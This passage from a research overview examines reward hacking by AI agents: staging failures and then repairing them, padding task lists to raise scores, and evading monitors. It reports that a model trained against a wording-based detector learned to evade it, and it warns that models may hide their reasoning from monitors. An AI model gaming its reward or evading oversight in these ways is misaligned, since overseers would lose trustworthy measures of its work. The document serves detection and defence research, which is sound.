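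A run counted as clean if the monitor found nothing, so any cheating the monitor could not recognise counted as honest work. Most of the tricks the paper describes involve finding the answer or tampering with the tests. To catch staged failures, the team would also have to add a pattern for edits that break working code and are later reversed.

A monitor may also stop working once an agent is penalized for triggering it. *hacktrace* (2026) used different detectors as penalties while training Qwen3-8B, a small language model. The model learned to evade a detector that relied on the wording of its output. A detector that read the model's internal activity kept working, though only over 120 to 360 steps of training. Rogero similarly warns that if developers monitor a model's written reasoning for cheating and include the monitor in the reward, the model may learn to hide its reasoning and continue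 to cheat.

### Can a monitor recognise work that an agent made for itself?

Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, tested a similar case. An agent has to check four orders against delivery records, and its score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete, but it can also change the list. If it has completed two of the four, it can raise its score from 50% to 67% by adding two orders that nobody asked for and completing them. The extra orders do no damage, so this is more like the compiler agent's easy tests than a staged failure, but in either case a monitor has to notice that the agent created the work itself.

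Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite flagged none of five such runs, and none of 25 later ones. In the first set, it usually described the extra orders correctly but did not treat them as a way to raise the score. It failed to flag them even when its instructions defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress. Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model, flagged all 25 of the later runs and none of 25 similar honest ones, but its explanations described things that had not happened. When it received extra evidence about each step, it wrongly flagged 15 of the honest runs too. Kezendirane scripted all these runs, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents pad their lists.

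Simple rules worked better for tricks known in advance. In 60 unscripted runs, a program with two rules caught all 14 attempts at the known tricks and wrongly flagged one of 35 honest failures. Gemini caught nine attempts and also wrongly flagged one honest failure. This is encouraging for software, where a rule can easily describe a staged failure: the agent's own edit made a passing test fail, and the agent then earned a reward for making it pass. But honest mistakes fit this rule too, and a language model may not be good at telling them apart from staged failures. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that models tended to excuse suspicious code as poor engineering, even after receiving more specific instructions.

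### Counting, replaying and retraining

A single accidental failure may look the same as a staged one, so it helps to count failures over many runs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares four coding agents on both the bugs they fix and the failures their repairs introduce. It calls the extra work these failures create for developers a "regression tax". Claude Code and Codex fixed the most bugs and also did best at reducing such failures. If an agent fixes more bugs over time but also causes more, that is a reason to check whether it is causing some of them for the reward.

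Kezendirane's method of labelling runs suggests another test. In one example, two agents each scored 100% with only half the orders correct. One had made honest mistakes, while the other had removed its unfinished orders from the list. Restoring the missing orders reduced the second agent's score to 50% but did not change the first agent's score. A designer could similarly rescore the imagined coding agent that broke and restored the same line five times. Without those cycles, it would have earned 10 points instead of 33.

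This calculation shows how much reward the agent earned from the cycles, but it doesn't prove that the agent learned them because of that reward. To test this, the designer needs to retrain the agent without the repair bonus and count the damage it causes, which the similar ablation in *Pokémon Red* did not do. Retraining is affordable for a small game agent, but it may be too expensive to repeat for a large language model, and usually only the developer can do it. An experiment on a smaller model would cost less, though a larger model might behave differently.

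| Remedy | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Score the state | Any gain from causing and repairing a problem, if the measure is accurate | Slow learning when nobody can score unfinished work; cheating on the measurement |
| Charge for damage | Staging, if the charge is large enough and someone notices the damage | Hidden damage; an agent too timid to do its job |
| Pay once, or cap the total | Endless repetition | The first staged failure; old problems presented as new; real problems beyond the cap |
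| Pay only for outside problems | Staging that the records trace to the agent | Indirect causes and neglect; accidents that the agent has no reason to clear up |
| Compare with what would have happened anyway | Reward for problems that would not have arisen without the agent | Offsetting or renewed staging if the baseline is wrong; the cost of a simulator or a second run |
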